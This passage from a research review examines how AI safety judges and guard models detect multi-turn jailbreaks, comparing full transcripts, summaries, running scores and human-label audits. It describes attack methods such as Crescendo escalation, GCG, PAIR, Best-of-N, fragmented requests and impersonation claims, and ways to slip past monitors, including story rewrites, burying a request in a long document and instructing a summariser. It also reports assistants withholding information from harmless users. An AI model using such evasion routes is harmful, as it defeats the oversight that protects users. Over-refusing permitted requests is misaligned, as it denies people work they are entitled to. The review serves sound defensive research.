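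This result doesn't contradict the prediction that history reveals intent spread across several turns, because the detector read only the user's messages. When a user gets the chatbot to write the incriminating content, the chatbot's replies are more useful evidence of intent.

The same limitation applies to the study's Llama Guard baseline. The team gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 only the user's messages. On the human-written attacks, its AUROC was 0.45 with three messages at a time and 0.44 with all messages. On the successful Crescendo attacks, it was 0.14 with one message, 0.15 with three and 0.19 with all messages. Llama Guard classifies messages and replies by their visible content, and by that standard many WildChat conversations look more harmful than a carefully phrased attack. Sheta and colleagues therefore attribute these figures to an unsuitable task and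 draw no general conclusion about the model.

Their most useful warning for operators is that a threshold chosen using synthetic harmless chats may not work on real ones. Early in the project, the team tested the detector on 183 harmless chats written by Gemini 2.5 Pro about subjects such as cooking and travel. With three-message windows, the AUROC was 0.98, and the best threshold on this data wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations.

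The real chats were longer, and many contained role-play, technical instructions or sensitive subjects. Some contained jailbreak templates, which the team left in the harmless set, so not every flag was a mistake. Even so, a detector that flags nine in ten ordinary conversations is useless. The harmless conversations in Conf-Guard's four synthetic datasets are also polite questions written by a language model. A threshold that halts 5% of those could halt a much larger share of real conversations, whether or not the judge reads the history.

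### A few harmful sentences in a long text

A language model answering a question about a text might be less affected by dilution than a gradient is, because it can in principle ignore irrelevant text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They built numbered lists of sentences from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and asked each model for the numbers of the harmful ones. Using artificial lists let them vary one thing at a time. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

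In the main tests, the lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and recall, the share of harmful sentences the models found, fell as the lists got longer. In a separate test of dilution, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Recall fell again, and so did precision, the share of flagged sentences that were harmful.

When the researchers raised the proportion of harmful text in the list from 5% to 50%, the models found harmful sentences more reliably but also flagged harmless ones more often. Performance averaged over the two classes was best when about a quarter of the text was harmful. The proportion is probably much smaller in most harmful conversations.

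In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last third. If this held for chats, a judge would detect harm more reliably in the angry opening about the former partner than in the final request. But a judge's prompt can direct attention to the final message, and the task in this study did not call for such an instruction.

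Surrounding text sometimes helped. When the models judged one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama 3 found 98% of the toxic comments in one dataset, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. When given a list, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences, though often the wrong ones. When harm was rare, Llama 3 did slightly better overall with a list than with single sentences on two of the three datasets. Having other text for comparison seems to help a model set its threshold for flagging, though it also makes individual harmful sentences easier to miss.

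Finding every harmful sentence is also a stricter task than giving one verdict on a conversation. If a model detected each harmful sentence with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, it would detect at least one in a conversation with ten such sentences more than 99% of the time, but would detect a single harmful sentence only 40% of the time. Dilution should therefore matter least when a user is persistently abusive and most when a single remark changes the meaning of a request.

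The lists had no storyline, so the study measured how well models find harmful sentences among unrelated ones. It didn't test whether they would recognize a conversation that changes direction gradually, with each message depending on the one before. The models are also small and old by current standards.

Newer and larger models still have this problem, at least when they read records of AI agents at work. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, and that periodic reminders in the transcript recovered part of the loss. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Few chats approach 800,000 tokens, but an operator who tests a judge only on short conversations could miss a similar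 drop in accuracy.

Probes that average a model's activations over every token before scoring them can dilute a short harmful passage. Fifty harmful tokens make up a quarter of the average in a 200-token text but 1% in a 5,000-token one. Anthropic describes this weakness and uses a moving average instead, so that a short harmful passage can still produce a high score. The sliding window also looks for the worst passage, but a short window can't connect an angry opening to a question asked 40 exchanges later.

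### History that clears a user

All these experiments test whether conversation history helps a detector find harm. History can also show that a suspicious request is harmless, as with the user who was settling their mother's estate. The best evidence on this comes from tests of assistants, which decide how to answer a user, rather than judges.

*Useless but Safe?* uses 398 requests that look harmful but come from a simulated user with a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explains that they are taking a marketing course. The researchers ran 5,970 conversations of up to 12 turns with 14 assistants. For each request, they wrote a checklist, averaging 18 items, of the information that would serve the harmless purpose. One language model counted how many items the assistant had covered, and another scored each reply for harmfulness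 from 1 to 5, with scores of 4 and above counted as harmful.

The following table shows four of the assistants. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of checklist items covered. The last column gives the percentage of conversations containing a harmful reply, counting first only the opening reply and then the whole conversation with clarifications.

| Assistant | First reply, purpose unstated | Single reply, purpose stated | Conversation with clarifications | Conversations with a harmful reply |
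|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 7.9 → 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 5.6 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 9.4 → 65.0 |

These assistants provided roughly twice as much information when the user stated the purpose at the start, so they had initially withheld it because they misread the user, not because they lacked it. Thirteen of the 14 assistants covered even more when the user explained the purpose over several turns, but this result is weaker than it looks because a conversation gives an assistant several replies in which to cover the list.

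The assistants responded more to information than to pressure. When the user explained their purpose, the next reply covered 16.4 percentage points more of the list than that assistant's average. When the user only objected or rephrased the request, the next reply was 7.1 points below that average. A judge that behaved the same way would be useful because it would clear users who give a relevant reason, but not those who just insist.

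But every assistant also produced harmful replies in more conversations, partly because there were more replies that could be harmful. In conversations without clarifications, the average score of the worst reply rose by 0.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 1.8 for Qwen3-Next-80B, compared with 0.6 and 2.4 when the user clarified. So clarification itself increased harmfulness, by an amount that varied between assistants. Clarifying by giving a reason raised a reply's harmfulness by 0.32 points relative to the assistant's average, while repeating the request with its purpose included raised it by 0.84.

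Every user in the study was harmless by design, which limits what a judge's developer can conclude from this result. A malicious user could type the same sentence about a marketing course. If 95 of 100 people who give that explanation are honest, clearing all 100 prevents 95 false alarms but lets five harmful requests through. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a question about parody accounts and unacceptable for one about nerve agents, so it is a matter for the policy rather than for how much history the judge reads.

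An assistant can also answer only the safe part of a question or ask what the user needs, while a judge usually has to pass or flag the whole message. The size of the improvement in assistants is therefore a poor guide to how many false positives a judge would avoid.

### The missing comparison for large prompted judges

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of dialogue turns shown to a large prompted judge and measured both its accuracy and its verdict flips. This is a serious gap because a large model with a written policy is a natural choice for a final judge. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge but measured the effect of history only for Llama Guard 3. *Jagged Judges* (2026) measured verdict flips in nine large models under repeated and altered prompts but did not change how much of a conversation they read.

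The closest substitute for such an experiment adds documents instead of dialogue. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question before answering it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding harmless documents, which should make no difference, changes a safety verdict. They added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. The judges were three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion parameters) prompted with Llama Guard's instructions.

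When judging the questions, the five models changed 10.9% of their verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of these flips were from a correct "unsafe" to a wrong "safe". The prompted GPT-OSS models flipped less often than the Llama Guard models and missed fewer harmful questions. When the same judges assessed replies, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts, and the smaller GPT-OSS model changed the most, at about 15%. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that gives stable verdicts when context is added around requests will also do so when it is added around replies.

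For most of the judges, the first passage caused most of the flips and further passages added few, whereas dilution alone would predict much more damage from ten passages than from one. Part of the effect may come from the template that combines the passages with the question, since it is added with the first passage and changes the form of the input. Two of the guard models showed some sign of dilution. As the number of passages around a question rose from one to ten, the share of flips that made the verdict worse rose from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4.

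The passages' subject had a modest effect. When judging replies, four of the five models flipped slightly less often with random passages than with relevant ones. Earlier turns in a chat are usually on a related subject, so they may be harder for a judge to set aside than an unrelated encyclopedia entry. Neither giving the GPT-OSS models more reasoning effort nor telling the judges about the added context helped much.

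Documents are a poor stand-in for conversation history in one important respect, because the passages were irrelevant to the verdict by design and every flip was therefore a sign of instability. Earlier turns are sometimes the best evidence available, and then a judge should change its verdict after reading them, so flips and accuracy have to be measured together. If a longer history corrects five verdicts in 100 and makes five others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the judge has become much harder to predict.

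The missing experiment would keep the final exchange fixed and show the judge one, three, ten and all of the preceding turns. It would need some histories that show the request is harmful, some that show it is harmless and some that are irrelevant. Ordinary chats alone would not be enough. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), assistants in real conversations often answer about as well with a reduced history as with all of it. If safety verdicts follow the same pattern, an average over ordinary chats would hide the few conversations in which an early message determines the right verdict. Researchers would also have to run the judge several times on identical input, to separate changes in its verdict caused by the history from those that would have happened anyway.

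## Comparisons of summaries, compressed transcripts and running scores

A judge that reads the full transcript has more text to process with each user message, and the experiments on context scope give little assurance that the extra text improves its verdicts. Several teams have instead tried giving the judge the useful part of the conversation in a shorter or better organised form.

### Keeping only the user's messages

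The simplest way to shorten a transcript is to delete the assistant's replies, which are usually much longer than the user's messages. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained guard models on conversations shortened this way. M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn") began as an attack technique. Earlier research had found that packing the messages of a multi-turn jailbreak into one structured prompt often made it more successful. Kim reasoned that if the packed version preserves the attack, a guard model could learn to recognise it in that form.

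Kim tried formatting the user messages as a hyphen-bulleted list, a numbered list, and a short Python function that stores them as variables. In the former partner's case, the bulleted list would give the judge six lines: the angry opening, four routine messages and the question about the account. The only warning sign is still there, and it makes up a larger share of what the judge reads.

The experiment used three guard models with 8 billion parameters each: Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Kim fine-tuned them on 779 conversations, either in full or in one of the three formats. About half of the conversations were unsafe. The main test used 2,037 conversations from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. The table gives recall in percent, averaged over three training runs.

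| Guard model | Full transcript | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Kim emphasises the result for Qwen3Guard with hyphens, where recall rose by 39 points while the average input shrank from 3,231 tokens to 173. In the other eight comparisons, compression lowered recall.

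The Qwen3Guard result is also hard to interpret. Replacing the hyphens with numbers cut recall by 60 points, although the messages were identical. A model that had learned to recognise harmful requests should do about equally well with either format. Kim reports no false-positive rate for the main test, so a model that labelled nearly every hyphenated list unsafe would have scored just as well. Kim also used different random seeds for this configuration than for the others. The full-transcript version of Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while every other configuration varied, so training may not have changed that model's verdicts at all.

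A smaller test did include harmless conversations, with 93 of them alongside 102 attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught 98% of the attacks in every format and wrongly flagged only one or two harmless conversations. Compression can evidently work for some attacks, but the same model caught a quarter or less of the attacks in the larger test.

Kim also reports that compression reduces training from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000, a factor of 93. Much of that reduction depends on Kim's assumptions that the full-transcript method requires a chatbot to generate the missing replies first (7.3 million tokens) and then trains the guard on every partial conversation (the first turn, the first two turns and so on). The compressed method uses each conversation once. In Kim's example of ten turns, with 100 tokens in each message and each reply, the full-transcript method needs 21,000 tokens and the compressed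 one 1,000. Training once on each finished transcript, with existing replies, would take 2,000. The saving when the guard is in use doesn't depend on these assumptions.

Deleting the assistant's replies also removes evidence. Kim argues that the user's messages show most of the intent, but acknowledges that without the replies the judge can't tell when the assistant has begun to comply. In the Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues tested, the assistant's replies contained most of the harmful material.

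Guard models without this special training also do badly on lists of user requests. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful computer tasks into steps that look harmless one at a time, then gave guard models a growing number of steps. Llama Guard 3, which did best, flagged 4% of the tasks from the first step, 22% from the first three and 27% from all of them. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all flagged 15–17%, so a larger model of the same kind would probably not solve the problem.

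### Encoding each turn and then relating them

A detector can also keep the replies and save computation by processing the messages separately. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage detector of this kind. All four authors work for Zscaler, which sells security software.

In the first stage, a small language model reads each message on its own, along with a marker for its author. It produces one list of 768 numbers that represents the whole message and another list for each token. In the second stage, a four-layer network receives the message representations in order and compares each with all the others, so it can detect patterns such as a return to a subject the assistant had refused to discuss. It can also use the token representations from any message. It outputs the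 probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

The saving arises because a standard model compares every token with every other in each layer. Processing 24 messages of 256 tokens together therefore requires 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons per layer. Processing them separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second stage adds relatively few more.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They compared it with general-purpose models prompted to do the same job.

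| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.51 |

The reported lead over Opus 4.7 is 0.07, but the recall and precision given for Opus (78.3% and 90.6%) imply an F1 of 0.84, which would make the lead 0.10. One of the three figures for Opus must be wrong.

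The two Llama rows come close to the missing experiment on how much history a large prompted judge should read. Recall was almost the same with four turns as with the full conversation, but the prompts also differed. With the full conversation, the model assessed the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak tactics separately, and the majority of these three assessments decided the verdict. The study didn't measure how many individual verdicts changed.

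The comparison with Claude favours the trained detector because the detector's training data and the test data share sources. Four collections of ordinary chats (UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2) supplied safe conversations for both, including 6,665 of the 8,182 in the test. Hu and colleagues also generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks, using strategies that appear in the training data, such as gradual escalation and inserting a single harmful message into a harmless chat. They removed any test conversation that matched a training conversation in full, in its first or last user message, or in two or more consecutive turns at the start or end. The detector therefore can't rely on memorised conversations, but it can still learn the style of each source. They nevertheless call the test "out-of-distribution". Results for the public attack collections alone would be more informative,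 but the paper gives only overall figures.

Claude had no such training, and the paper doesn't include its prompt. Some of the test's source datasets count any attempted jailbreak, while others count only those that produced a harmful reply, so the score mixes judgments of requests with judgments of replies. If Claude was prompted to judge one and the label recorded the other, a correct verdict would count as an error.

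Comparisons between versions of the detector are more reliable because they all had the same training data. When the team replaced the second stage with a simple average of the message representations, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%, so relating the turns to each other clearly helped on this test. Although the average ignores the order of the messages, it still reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the full detector. It must therefore be possible to tell most of these attacks from the safe chats without following how the conversation develops.

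The detector also reads at most 256 tokens of each message, so an attacker could hide a harmful request at the end of a long pasted document. It keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 exchanges. In the former partner's case, it would still have the angry opening after four routine exchanges, but not after 40.

### Keeping a running score

A system can avoid rereading the conversation by recording a few numbers after each turn. Conf-Guard's score, for instance, includes a measure of how unusual a turn looks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* extends this idea with three signals meant to show risk building up.

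The first signal is drift, or how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject. The software converts the opening and the current state of the conversation into vectors *e*₀ and *e*ₜ and calculates 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ). The second is accumulated information. The software extracts names, organisations, places and identifiers from the assistant's replies, gives more weight to sensitive details, and estimates how complete the user's resulting profile is. The third is compliance. The software uses a list of keywords to identify refusals and hedged answers, and the signal rises if these have become rarer over recent turns.

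After rescaling the first and third signals to lie between 0 and 1, the system combines them:

*R*ₜ = 0.35 *D*ₜ + 0.45 *I*ₜ + 0.20 *C*ₜ

Here *D*ₜ is drift, *I*ₜ is accumulated information and *C*ₜ is compliance, which is 0.5 when there is no trend. If the values at turn 2 are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.07 + 0.045 + 0.10, or about 0.22. If they rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 by turn 7, the score is about 0.49, which is above the suggested warning level of 0.45.

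The test used 1,200 synthetic conversations with eight user messages each. Half were attacks of three kinds: splitting a forbidden request into fragments, wearing down the assistant's refusals, and collecting details about a person. Each attack had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The weighted sum had an AUROC of only 0.60.

They then replaced the sum with a small neural network of about 52,000 parameters. After each turn, the network receives the three signals and five other numbers, including the length of the reply and a score from an ordinary one-turn filter, but not the text itself. It combines these inputs with a memory of earlier turns to estimate the probability that the conversation is unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.99.

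The following table compares AUROC on this test, on a version paraphrased by GPT-4o mini, and on attacks that the paper describes as human-written. An extra training objective discouraged the second network from learning features specific to one kind of attack.

| Detector | Synthetic | Paraphrased | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Network | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
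| Network with extra objective | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), full transcript | – | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), full transcript | – | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4o mini, full transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The two guard models took the paraphrased test in a larger version with five kinds of attack.

Near-perfect results on the synthetic conversations are weak evidence of how well any of these detectors works. Paraphrasing alone lowered the network's AUROC by 0.16, so the network had partly learned the templates that generated the data. Llama Guard 3 had no training on the templates but still did much worse on the human-written attacks, though Qwen3Guard had no such drop. The human-written test used 750 attacks and 222 harmless chats from a different source, so a detector could gain some accuracy by telling the sources apart.

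A network can have a good AUROC but an unusable threshold. The network caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks at the threshold chosen on synthetic data, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the attacks would have flagged 16% of the harmless chats.

The network also failed on some unfamiliar kinds of attack. When the researchers left one kind out of the paraphrased training data and tested on it, AUROC was 0.91 for wearing down refusals, 0.16 for fragmented requests and 0.08 for collecting personal details. In the last two cases, the network usually rated the harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks. The choice of examples probably caused the failure on personal details. The harmless conversations discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names than the attacks, which concerned invented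 people, so the accumulation signal rose faster in the harmless conversations.

Drift has a similar weakness. The two conversations that end in the account question drift by roughly the same amount, and the measure does not capture that one user is angry and the other is grieving.

The main advantage of a running score is that it can raise an alarm before a conversation ends. On the first synthetic test, the original network crossed its threshold an average of 1.8 turns before the end of an attack, and the version with the extra objective crossed it 3.7 turns before. But the second version also flagged 29% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.8% for the first, so much of its earlier warning may come from a greater tendency to flag any conversation. The figures also don't show whether the alarm came before the first harmful reply. The paper defines time to detection relative to the start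 of the attack in one place and to the end of the conversation in another.

The method is also not clearly faster than a small guard model. The network itself takes a fraction of a millisecond, but calculating its three main signals took 73 milliseconds for a new turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds in one with 128 turns, because the software reprocessed the earlier text. Llama Guard 3 read a complete eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

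The paper's recommended setting needs checking before anyone relies on it. At a threshold of 0.492, the version with the extra objective reportedly catches every synthetic attack and flags none of 1,000 ordinary chats. At 0.476, the same table shows it catching 90% of attacks and flagging all of the ordinary chats. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks, so the recall figures can't both be right for the same test set. The false-positive figures also imply that every ordinary chat scored between 0.476 and 0.492. If so, a slight change in traffic could cause constant false alarms.

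*THRD* (2026) describes a design that keeps more of the meaning. One language model reads the history and looks for role-play, increasingly sensitive topics and steps that together form an attack. A separate check assesses each reply, because a partly helpful answer may not be a violation alone but can show that the conversation is moving toward harm. This design addresses the main weakness of keyword and name counts, but a language model has to read the history again.

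### When counting turns is enough

The stateful framework paper also reports a serious flaw in an older corpus it had used, a set of 1,800 conversations based on the CoSafe benchmark. All 750 gradual attacks in the corpus have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so a program that only counts user turns gets a perfect AUROC of 1.

This is a length confound, meaning that the two groups differ in length, so a test can separate them by length instead of the property it is supposed to measure. The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999 on the corpus, but the task was easy because a conversation with a single message can't drift from its opening. When the researchers compared the same attacks with 132 harmless chats that also had three user turns, the AUROC fell to 0.08, because the harmless chats changed subject more than the attacks did and so received higher scores.

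The corpus's labels also lowered the score of a more sensible judge, GPT-4o mini, which scored only 0.66 when reading the transcripts. Many of the one-turn comparison conversations are direct requests for harmful material, which a safety judge should flag, but the corpus counts them as negatives because they aren't gradual attacks. A developer choosing a detector from these results would have picked the turn counter over the language model.

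Anyone with a labelled test set can check for this problem by using the number of turns as the score and calculating its AUROC. A result well above 0.5 means that a detector could get part of its accuracy from length. Matching the lengths, as the researchers did in their synthetic conversations, removes this shortcut but not others, such as the number of names. Hu and colleagues partly guarded against the length shortcut by including 278 long harmless conversations in their test.

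Attacks may be longer than ordinary chats on some services, so length can be legitimate evidence there. But a detector that relies on length will mostly inconvenience people who have long conversations, and an attacker can avoid it by making the harmful request sooner.

### Writing a summary for the judge

A summary can preserve meaning that a score discards. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed test of a judge that works from a summary. It is a benchmark of how safely chatbots answer requests that accompany long documents, which average 5,424 words. The team divided the judging of the chatbots' replies among three copies of GPT-4o mini with different prompts.

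A risk analyser reads only the user's request, lists the possible dangers and describes what a safe and an unsafe reply might look like. A context summariser reads the document and the request, then writes a short summary of the relevant information. The final judge receives the request, the list of risks, the summary and the chatbot's reply, but not the document. It applies eight rules and returns 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe.

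The judge needs to know what the document contains to apply two of the rules. It should call a reply safe if the reply only repeats unsafe information from the document, and unsafe if the reply adds detail or new unsafe information. For example, a chatbot may mention an attack method from an article on computer security to explain the defence. A judge that hasn't seen the article could mistake this for advice on how to attack.

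Lu and colleagues tested the arrangement on 500 replies, half safe and half unsafe, that human annotators had labelled.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Risk analyser, summariser and final judge | 92.0% |
| The same without the summariser | 89.6% |
| ShieldLM, a guard model with 14 billion parameters | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 86.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 83.6% |

The summariser accounts for the difference between the first two rows, which is 12 of the 500 replies. The risk analyser may have contributed more, since the version without a summariser scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-4o mini alone. Annotators initially agreed on only about 82% of the labels, and the team reviewed the rest by hand, so a few debatable labels could account for much of the summariser's gain.

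The version without the summariser gave the judge no information from the document, so the comparison shows only that a summary is somewhat better than nothing. It does not show whether a summary is better than the full text. A fair test of that would give the same final judge the same rules and risk list, once with the summary and once with the full document.

The result also concerns replies to documents rather than requests in a dialogue. A document usually has a main subject that a summary can state, whereas the important fact in a conversation may be a single remark. In the account example, a summariser might report that the user "discussed phone contracts and formal letters, then asked about account access". This describes most of the conversation accurately but omits the estate in one version and the anger in the other, so the judge would again see two identical cases.

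LongSafety's summariser has some protection against this because it reads the request first and can select the details relevant to it. A system that saves money by updating one summary as the conversation proceeds condenses the opening before anyone has asked about the account, so it may drop the remark that later matters.

A summary can also turn a user's claim into a fact. If "the user says they are an executor" becomes "the user is an executor", the judge has no reason to doubt it. If the summary leaves out a refusal, a repeated request can look like a first one. If it doesn't record who introduced a harmful idea, the judge may blame the user for something the assistant suggested. A malicious user could also tell the summariser to describe the conversation as a safety exercise. LongSafety didn't test these failures. An operator could measure them by rejudging a sample of cases with the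 full transcript and examining every verdict that changes.

### Marking up the transcript

Even a judge that receives the full conversation can continue it instead of judging it. Chat models normally receive a conversation as separate messages, each labeled as coming from the user or the assistant, and write the next one. A developer who passes a transcript to a judge in this form gives it the same input as the chatbot it should be judging.

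Luque Pérez (2026), in *Inside Conversation Defense*, describes a guard used at Parloa, a company that makes AI agents for customer service calls. The guard, a prompted version of GPT-4.1 mini, sometimes began to respond as the agent instead of assessing the call. The team put the instructions and the whole transcript into a single message, so that the guard would treat the conversation as a document to examine. According to Luque Pérez, this cut false triggers of the content filter by 71% and response time by 46%, with no change to the model.

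The team also labelled the source of each turn. In one example, a caller says that a supervisor has already verified their identity and asks for the full Social Security number on file. The request is harmless if the claim is true. The transcript marks the caller's words as untrusted and system events as trusted, so the guard can look for a trusted record of the verification. The software also neutralises any markup in the caller's words to stop callers from forging such a record. Detection of callers who pretended to be someone else or to speak for the system was 11.6 percentage points higher with the marked-up transcript than with one in JSON, a common data format.

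Parloa used summaries only for the output of software tools. Instead of the full data returned by an identity check, the guard receives a short note that the check took place. This removed about 40% of the tokens and, according to Luque Pérez, gave attackers less material to imitate. It is safer than summarising what people said, provided the note also records whether the caller passed.

On 1,803 labelled conversations, the finished guard had a recall of 91.2% and correctly passed 95.3% of legitimate callers. The post describes this as adding no friction, although the guard flagged almost one legitimate caller in 20. Most of the impersonation attempts it missed were ordinary spoken claims that some step had already happened, rather than imitations of system markup.

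All of this is one company's account of its own product, based on its own test conversations and without enough detail for others to repeat the comparisons. The change of format is easy to try, however, and other judges described here already separate the transcript from the instructions. Berlin and Swanda put markers around the transcript, as does the adapted Llama Guard prompt in *TRACE*. Parloa's trust labels need more caution because they also mark the agent's own replies as trusted. If a caller tricks the agent into saying that verification is complete, the guard then checks the caller's next claim against a record that includes this false statement.

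## Audits against human labels and tests of consistency

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the labels it is compared with, which in this field often come from other language models. An audit compares the judge's verdicts with labels from people. In a consistency test, which needs no labels, researchers give the judge the same item again with some change that shouldn't matter and count how often the verdict changes. A judge can do well on one test and badly on the other. One that calls everything safe never changes its verdict, and one with good average accuracy may still give a particular user a different answer on a second run.

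### Accuracy on replies to attacks

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of harmful and harmless replies. Researchers then use it to decide whether attacks on chatbots have succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that this use differs from validation in three ways: attacks can distort a chatbot's text, each chatbot has its own style, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence.

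The team took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open chatbots with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- Direct prompting sends the request unaltered and samples several replies.
- GCG adds a string of tokens that an algorithm has chosen to make the chatbot begin by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the choice.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure.
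- Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

A judge called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled only the ones it had flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these, and outside annotators who had passed a short quiz labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. They scored each reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers and annotators agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

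Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The other 78% were false alarms. The paper prints 78% beside the 1,437, apparently because two percentages were swapped.

The team then tested four other judges (Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier) on 2,746 replies. For every combination of chatbot and attack, half the replies were harmful and half harmless, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

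Accuracy depended on both the attack and the chatbot. With direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier correctly labelled 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's replies, JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.64 under GCG and 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE, which is slightly worse than guessing.

These errors can make a weak attack look strong. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply the attack produced. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, an attack that collects 300 harmless replies has a 95% chance of counting as a success. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful in one of their comparisons.

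StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the 57% figure does not estimate the judges' accuracy on all chatbot responses. The test set is more like the responses that a screen passes to a final judge, and results this close to chance are alarming for a judge in that position.

But some of the apparent errors may arise because the annotators rated compliance, while Llama Guard detects harmful content. An earnest but useless answer to a harmful request could reasonably get different verdicts from them. The judges are also fairly old and small. HarmBench's classifier derives from Llama 2, and the audit includes no large model prompted with a detailed policy.

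Schwinn and colleagues recommend correcting success rates for precision and collecting several flagged replies before concluding that an attack has worked. They also offer ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which the judges were most often right. Restricting the test to these raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain is automatic, because the team chose the requests using the same judges and labels. The set may help researchers who compare attacks, but an operator can't restrict users to topics that are easy to judge.

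A second set, JudgeStressTest, is probably more useful to someone building a judge. It contains 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges was right. To check that these cases were hard in general, the team selected cases using three judges and tested the fourth. When the other three were all wrong, one held-out judge was right only 17% of the time, so these judges share many of their mistakes.

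### Accuracy after a change of style

An attack can change both the content of a reply and its style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the style. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who could not see the original labels then labelled the rewritten versions, and their labels matched the originals in 99% to 100% of cases.

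Stories had the largest effect, while bullet points made little difference. The effect of stories is shown here as the percentage of harmful replies each judge missed and the percentage of harmless replies it flagged.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, as a story | Wrongly flagged, original | Wrongly flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
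| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

The largest change was an increase of 0.24 in the false-negative rate (the share of harmful replies missed), or 12 of 50 replies. Llama Guard 3's rate changed by one reply. The other three judges flagged fewer replies, both harmful and harmless, when they read stories, as if their thresholds had been raised. An operator who knew about the problem could compensate by lowering the threshold for fiction.

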